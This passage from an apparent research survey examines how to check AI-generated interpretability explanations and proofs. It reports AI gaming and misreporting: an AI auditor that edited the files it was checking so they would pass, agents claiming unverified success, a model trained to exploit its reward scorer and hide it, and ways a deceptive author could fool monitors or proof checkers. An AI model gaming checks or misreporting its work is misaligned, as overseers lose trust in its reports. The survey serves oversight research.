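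In these experiments, checking a description is much easier than finding one. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser then has to write each description token by token. To check a description, a program runs the reconstructor on it once and compares two lists of numbers.

But the loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbaliser's text became garbled while its score rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the initial style keep the descriptions in English.

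### Audits of Claude

Anthropic used the system while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

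In another test, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An older method, which traces how internal features influence one another, confirmed this.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. When they instead replaced the model's activation with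 the one rebuilt from the edited text, its rhyme didn't change.

In a similar experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the added difference works like a new instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can write a message into the model, but not that the verbaliser had read the model correctly.

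The descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers made test prompts more realistic and altered the model's activations in ways that should raise or lower it. The measured rate generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that the rate would have moved the same way if the activations represented only how artificial a prompt looks.

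The most demanding test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered this motive. Without access to the model's training data, auditors won 12–15% of games when they could read descriptions and less than 3% when they couldn't. The improvement is large, but auditors still missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so failing to find one doesn't show that a model has none. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a system trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring program.

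### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target model has just processed. On ordinary text, the Opus 4.6 system was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about people and other named things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the errors were at least related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

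Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to identify the false claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstructor's output became. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one did, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

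Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though training might be expected to remove them if true claims help more with reconstruction. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four systems that Anthropic had released for open models, and judged that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported by the source text. Their measure is stricter because it counts claims the text doesn't support as well as claims it contradicts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

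Yet the same descriptions are very informative. When Lek and colleagues gave another AI model only a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, the model picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. Chalnev independently built a similar system in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that system's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

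### Starting from false descriptions

Claude's guesses in the warm start could bias everything the verbaliser later writes. Two researchers tested this in 2026 by changing the guesses and retraining the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used Anthropic's code but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control, which used ordinary guesses, reached an FVE of 0.70.

In one experiment, researchers added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to end every description with it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps in the main stage of training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

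The researchers then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the guesses in a way that would be hard to remove. After 100 training steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of these was about Carthage College. So training removed a bias that had nothing to do with the activation.

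Falsehoods about the text were much harder to remove. For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one system on these guesses, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims that both systems made about 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, because nobody knows what a true description of the activation would be.

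| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's own guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the full system after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false guesses almost caught up with the control on reconstruction, scoring 0.68 to the control's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An overseer who saw only these scores could not tell that the control made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Training also made the control less truthful, since its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds while its reconstructions improved.

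The 0.61 in the table comes from guesses that Claude wrote from the text alone, without seeing any activations. The reconstructor still reached most of the control's final score with them, so a high FVE doesn't show that whoever wrote a description looked inside the model.

The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can score so well. One is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even in descriptions meant to be entirely false, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes an experiment with a Gemma model in which removing the final paragraph, which is about the last token, damaged reconstruction far more than removing the other two paragraphs together. The researchers also trained a system on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached 0.67.

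Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about recipes and another about sermons, the reconstructor can learn to recognise a recipe from the kind of false claim.

The study covers one small, fairly old model and a small set of training documents. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, so results may be better with a larger model. But that system had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

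### A check that learns alongside the author

The reconstructor trains together with the verbaliser it scores, so the two could develop a private code in which false statements convey accurate information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

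Codes did appear in a simpler setting. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small systems on stories made from a template, so the true content of each story was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence vanished, while true claims kept their value. An overseer could run the same test on any system of this kind by training another reconstructor, which removes the description writer's influence over the check.

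Dingeto also changed claims, one at a time, in descriptions from Anthropic's released system for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true figure is probably higher, but many individual false claims could evidently go undetected.

Another researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each description at once. This hurt reconstruction about three times as much as replacing the topics and style, even though about 90% of those specific claims were already false. The two results differ on how much details matter, perhaps because changing one name leaves many other clues in place. Neither result suggests that the verbaliser would improve reconstruction much by getting the details right.

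### The model or its input

An accurate description may reveal nothing about the model's workings if it only repeats what was in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem in two earlier methods that answer questions about activations. One question was which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With a Llama model, the text-only version and the better of the two methods both got 64% of answers right. With a Ministral model, the text-only version scored higher, 68% to 61%. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without reading anything from inside the target model.

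The researchers then trained a target model on facts about fictional people that were not in the verbaliser's training data. The verbaliser's answers turned out to be based mostly on the people's names. The better method named the right country 72% of the time when a person's traits matched what the name would suggest, 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the traits among the people, and never when the traits were entirely made up.

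The verbaliser also gave some correct answers when it had information about the fictional people and the target didn't. It named the right favourite food 45% of the time, for example, by attributing its own information to the target.

These experiments didn't include natural language autoencoders, but the same doubt applies to the auditing game, where the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. Its own weights therefore already contained information about that motive. An auditor who wants to uncover a secret may not care whether it came from the activation or from the verbaliser, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model used to make a particular decision.

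If a verbaliser is copied from a suspect model, its descriptions are suspect too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it may report honestly even when the target would lie, because training rewards it for conveying the whole activation. This is not reassuring, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true.

### Repairing the reward

Several researchers have tried to reduce the false details in these descriptions. The one who replaced names and numbers also added a reward for mentioning only names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of descriptions that met this condition rose from 12% to 42%, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) hardly changed. So at least some of the false details were unnecessary for good reconstruction.

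Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task so that the verbaliser gets credit for descriptions that are correct but incomplete. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. If the reconstructor must give a single answer, the description doesn't improve that answer, and the verbaliser gets no credit. In the new version, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation blurred by random noise and uses the description to help remove the noise, so the information that the activation is horizontal becomes useful. On the three models they tested, 61–73% of claims were unsupported, compared with 78–84% under the original method.

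*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to recover the source text from an activation instead of reconstructing the activation. The training rewards the system for preserving the text's gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. For one Llama model, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The rewards also made more than a quarter of the outputs highly repetitive.

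All these repairs measure accuracy against the source text, which an overseer already has. No equivalent text exists for checking a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone. A verbaliser could become more accurate about names and dates without becoming more reliable about the model's motives.

Dingeto therefore trained the target model with small added components that had to predict chosen facts from its activations, which forced the model to keep those facts easy to read. A simple classifier, trained separately, could then check a description's claims about those facts. Even when an adversary rewrote descriptions to include false claims and still get a high reconstruction score, the classifier rated a true claim above a false one about 95% of the time. When the target model had not been trained this way, the classifier did no better than chance. But developers must decide in advance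 which facts to protect, and they are unlikely to think of a backdoor that someone else has planted.

### How auditors use the descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a reader can find a library book by its shelf mark without learning anything about the plot. Their argument fairly summarizes the experiments so far, so an overseer shouldn't treat the FVE as the probability that a description is true.

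Anthropic's auditors look for themes and for claims that recur across several tokens, then try to confirm what they find by other means. In the Russian case, they used the descriptions to decide where to look and found the evidence in the training data. When auditors follow up every lead this way, a false description wastes some of their time but does not by itself cause them to accept a false claim.

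A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better leads. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests based on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint has misled a model. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. They also developed versions that read activations from several layers and positions, and their descriptions contain fewer false claims.

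Follow-up checks can't catch what the descriptions never mention. Each description leaves part of the activation unexplained and covers one layer at one token, and long transcripts contain too many tokens to describe them all. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger. An auditor who finds no sign of a backdoor in a thousand descriptions therefore has little reason to conclude that there isn't one.

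## Experiments with AI agents that explain circuits

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time. Explaining a circuit requires describing what each of its parts does across many inputs, which usually takes a series of experiments. AI agents can now design and run these experiments. They produce explanations much faster than people can judge them, so researchers have looked for ways to score the explanations automatically.

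### Scoring explanations by prediction

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a method for explaining GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4. GPT-4 looked at texts in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be at each token of some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guesswork. OpenAI scored explanations for 307,200 neurons. Most scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

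In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of these high-scoring explanations. They collected sentences containing something the explanation covered, and the neuron responded to only 64% of them. The explanation also covered only half of the text they found that activated the neuron. For example, the "days of the week" neuron did not respond to a mention of Thursday but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

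The scores were so generous because each was based on ten snippets of text, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random snippets contains "2001". If one snippet in a thousand contains it, the false explanation can get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

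Huang and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with those from other inputs and found no evidence that the neurons affected the model's output as the explanations implied. OpenAI had warned that its explanations described correlations and ignored a neuron's downstream effects.

Researchers later applied this kind of scoring to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many "features" that are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores also vary a lot for irrelevant reasons. In one model studied in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the random choice of examples accounted for 59%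 of the variation in prediction scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

A program can even do well on some of these tests without an explanation. In one common test, a language model sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the program behind a public set of these tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the snippets that didn't fit and 1.9 in those that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the snippets that didn't fit, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of snippet. Language models that read the explanation were right 83.8% of the time.

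Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, so published comparisons aren't necessarily wrong. But a scoring model trained on such tests could learn to count. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and checking that the score drops sharply when explanations are shuffled among features. In a version of OpenAI's test built from ordinary passages, one scoring model's correlation was 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Prediction scores can therefore contain real information about an explanation, but we need a comparison like this to know how much.

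### Comparing an agent with human experts

Haklay and colleagues gave their Claude-based agent the circuits from six published analyses, including the Mary and John circuit. They told the agent which parts belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what those parts did. It could check where a head attended, see which words a part's output made more likely, and patch activations. After each set of results, it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It used about 14 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged which of the agent's explanations matched which human ones.

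The agent often agreed with the human experts, though rarely on everything. But a simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results, and Claude wrote its explanation in one go. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final answers couldn't show what they added.

The human explanations were also a poor standard. One of these six analyses was the source of the "previous token head" that attended most to the previous token in only 42% of passages. The researchers tested that head because the agent's experiments had not supported its label. Another analysis described how a Llama model keeps track of which object is in which box. It labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", or heads that find the right object and copy it. Over 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the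 time. An agent that noticed this would score lower for disagreeing with the experts.

Agreement with the published explanations did not always come from experiments, either. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it correctly listed all the name mover, S-inhibition and induction heads by number. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Claude said it didn't know the published result for the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example.

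Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results for the Mary and John circuit with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the experiments. Accuracy hardly dropped at lower levels of noise, which could be because Claude relied on memory or because it could still see the pattern despite the noise.

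A good score on published circuits is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would explain a new circuit. An overseer would mostly want the agent for circuits that nobody has explained, so its explanations couldn't be compared with human ones.

### Swapping parts that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what they copy (OV). The distance between the two heads is

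distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap, and is 0 if they are identical. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. For the Mary and John circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the best scored 0.12. Random groupings averaged −0.28.

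This test measures the network itself, so a badly labelled head in a published paper does not distort it. But it checks only how the heads are grouped, so an explanation that groups every head correctly and misdescribes what each group does gets the same score as a correct one. The method also covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues used 40 examples per circuit. Two heads that do nothing on those examples will seem interchangeable even if one responds to a backdoor's trigger. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

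### Circuits whose mechanisms are known

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 small transformers whose mechanisms were known in advance. Each one runs a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known part. The 84 circuits have 163 parts in total. An agent has to label each part with one of five roles, describe what it does, and work out what task the whole circuit performs.

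The researchers' own agent observes part of a network, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent can propose another, up to three per part. In one network, for example, the output at each position is the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that one MLP gave similar outputs for all letters except "x", for which its output was very different. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The network's answers changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

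Two language models graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of detailed descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
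| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels in this benchmark are easier to guess than a choice of five suggests, because attention heads can have only two of the labels and MLPs only the other three. Giving each component the most common label for its type would get 64% right without any experiments. The detailed descriptions are a better test of understanding, and no model scored above 0.59 on those.

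Khan and colleagues also rated the agent's intermediate steps on 17 of the parts. For the three proprietary models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. More of the problems came in designing tests and writing code. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes, so many of its hypotheses remained unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote much more reliable code but designed weaker tests.

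These ratings show that the agents found it easier to propose a reasonable hypothesis than to find out whether it was true. They don't show that the hypotheses were usually correct, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be false.

### When testing is the hard part

One of the agent's planned tests could support a false explanation. The network flags spam keywords, and one of its MLPs checks each word separately. The agent proposed that this MLP combines information from earlier words. To test this, it planned to patch the MLP's output at spam words, disable one neuron, and see whether performance dropped. But performance could drop whether or not the MLP uses earlier words. A drop would show only that the MLP matters, which the agent already knew because the MLP was part of the circuit.

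Running an intervention like this takes very little computation. Choosing one whose result would differ if the explanation were false is harder, because it requires thinking of other ways the network might work. That is also much of what makes finding an explanation hard. Checking an explanation therefore takes less computation than finding one here, but it is much less clear that it takes less skill.

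An overseer could ask the author to supply tests along with the explanation, and then judge only whether each test could expose a mistake in the claim it is meant to support. Khan and colleagues' human raters did this for the agents' test plans, but they also had the right answers, which an overseer would not have for an unexplained network. An untrusted author could also choose tests that a false explanation would pass.

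A reader may not be able to tell from a finished explanation whether the agent tested it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still described 65% of the tasks correctly, down from 75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described 69% correctly, down from 83%. The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that used the same Claude model without a prescribed procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An overseer should therefore ask for the code and results of every experiment, including those that failed.

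Untested guesses may succeed less often on a large model than on small networks that run tidy programs. Khan and colleagues tried their agent on ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the right answer for one that helped produce it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result is a good reason not to rely on benchmark scores alone.

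Better tools seem to help. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with a library of 32 interpretability methods and a separate agent that checks the experiments. The system received the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers themselves, and had to design and run its own tests. Human experts rated it on four aspects and scored it roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code on each. It scored 92% for carrying out the experiments. Design was its weakest aspect, at 83%, and the score for papers about safety was only 67%. All the claims came from published research, so the study provides little evidence of how often the system would reject a false one.

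### Agents that audit research

Other researchers have used agents to check finished work. Reading an AI author's report is not enough to check its work, because the report may be wrong about what happened. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had been verified. The survey also reports that automated reviewers tend to overrate papers written by language models and to penalise statements that point out risks.

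In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that runs a research project's code. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. The auditor uses checklists to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether it can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. Human experts worked through the same checklists.

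In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the Mary and John circuit. It reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, the AI author reported a correlation of 0.66, while the auditor got 0.72. The AI author had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert missed this.

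The auditor agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 others. Agreement fell to about 45% when the auditor could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it. It usually took less than half an hour on an AI-written project and about an hour on a human-written one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

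These numbers probably make the auditor look somewhat better than it is. It examined each project three times, and the researchers counted a failure if it reported one in any run. Some of the extra failures arose because the auditor and the experts read the checklist differently, for example on whether repeated code counts as redundant. Only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts also helped write the study. Even so, the auditor clearly caught real errors at much lower cost, but the experts caught 20 that it missed.

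An audit like this establishes whether the evidence is real and matches the report. It is less useful for deciding whether the explanation leaves out a mechanism that none of the experiments activated. None of these studies included an AI author that deliberately tried to mislead the auditor, so they measure how well agents catch ordinary mistakes.

The auditor's success also depends on what the author provides. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, but only 12% of papers without code. No agent reproduced more than 15% of the papers without code. An overseer who accepts explanations without code will often be unable to tell a false result from a true one that the auditor failed to reproduce.

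More worryingly, Bai and colleagues' auditor sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. This happened in early runs, and the researchers responded by restricting its access to files and using version control to detect changes. An overseer who uses an AI auditor likewise needs to keep the original model, code and data where neither the author nor the auditor can change them.

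## Evidence from mathematics and AI research

AI agents write proofs, software and training methods as well as explanations of circuits, and the accuracy of the checks in those fields ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance.

### Models that check their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much the accuracy of a language model's answers improves when the model rereads them and drops those it judges to be wrong. They call this improvement the generation-verification gap. If 60% of the original answers are right and 66% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 6 percentage points. They also divide the gap by the original error rate, which in this example gives 6/40, or 15%.

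On school maths problems, the gap depended heavily on how the model checked answers. Song and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-1.5. When the models reasoned in writing before judging an answer right or wrong, the relative gap was between 1% and 4% for every size except the smallest, which gained nothing. When they judged answers immediately, the gap was 7.5% for the model with 7 billion parameters and −6.1% for the one with 14 billion, which means that checking made the larger model's results worse.

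The gap nearly disappeared on trivia questions, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Most models also gained nothing on small Sudoku puzzles. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but that doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check.

These models are weak by current standards, and newer ones would do better at Sudoku. But the trivia result should worry an overseer who plans to have one copy of a model check another copy's explanations. If both copies lack information about how a mechanism works, rereading the explanation won't supply it.

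### The Riemann hypothesis

Formal mathematics has the best check of any field. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the function ζ equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

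Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the complete proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took 28 minutes. The proof fills 61.6 gigabytes when written out as raw logical steps.

Until recently, writing a formal proof could be a huge project even when mathematicians already had an ordinary proof. Formalising the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, to which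 more than 700 people have contributed.

People can accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, but they have to trust that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and that the checking programs work.

### Trusting the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An obvious way to state Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This statement is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

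Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too weak may still have a valid proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement takes two lines: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to supply it. To make sure that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not a similar one, volunteers put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools.

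Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To know what Axiom proved, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

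This is good evidence against an honest mistake, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. It does little to rule out deception, because an author who wants to deceive would choose definitions that make the theorem provable.

Readers can also mistake what a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. But having code did not always mean that Lean had checked the main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result.

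A Lean proof can prove the same theorem as a written proof but use a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which the company published both as a paper and in Lean. They found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. An AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, so it may change the argument without saying so. The theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

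Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, and mathematicians resolve ambiguities every day. The practical risk for an overseer is that a false explanation can accompany a valid proof, which is already a risk with compact proofs.

### Trusting the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you take a number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, that the proof checker Lean accepted.

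In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains what went wrong. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, skipped one check on a certain kind of definition, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. Three days later, another user reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team had a fix within an hour.

Lean users can also run a proof through nanoda, a separate checker written by a different programmer. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

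Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and then can't start. De Moura replied that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs.

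De Moura's answer is persuasive for ordinary errors, which are very unlikely to trigger flaws in both programs at once. But an author could deliberately search for a proof that exploits flaws in both. A second checker makes that search harder, but it reduces the overseer's risk less than a second, independent test would.

The Lean team has since tried to fix the flaws. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory contains none. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. The compiler that turns con-leche into a program could still have bugs, so a colleague used AI to translate con-leche into another language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now let a false proof through only if it occurred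 in both languages.

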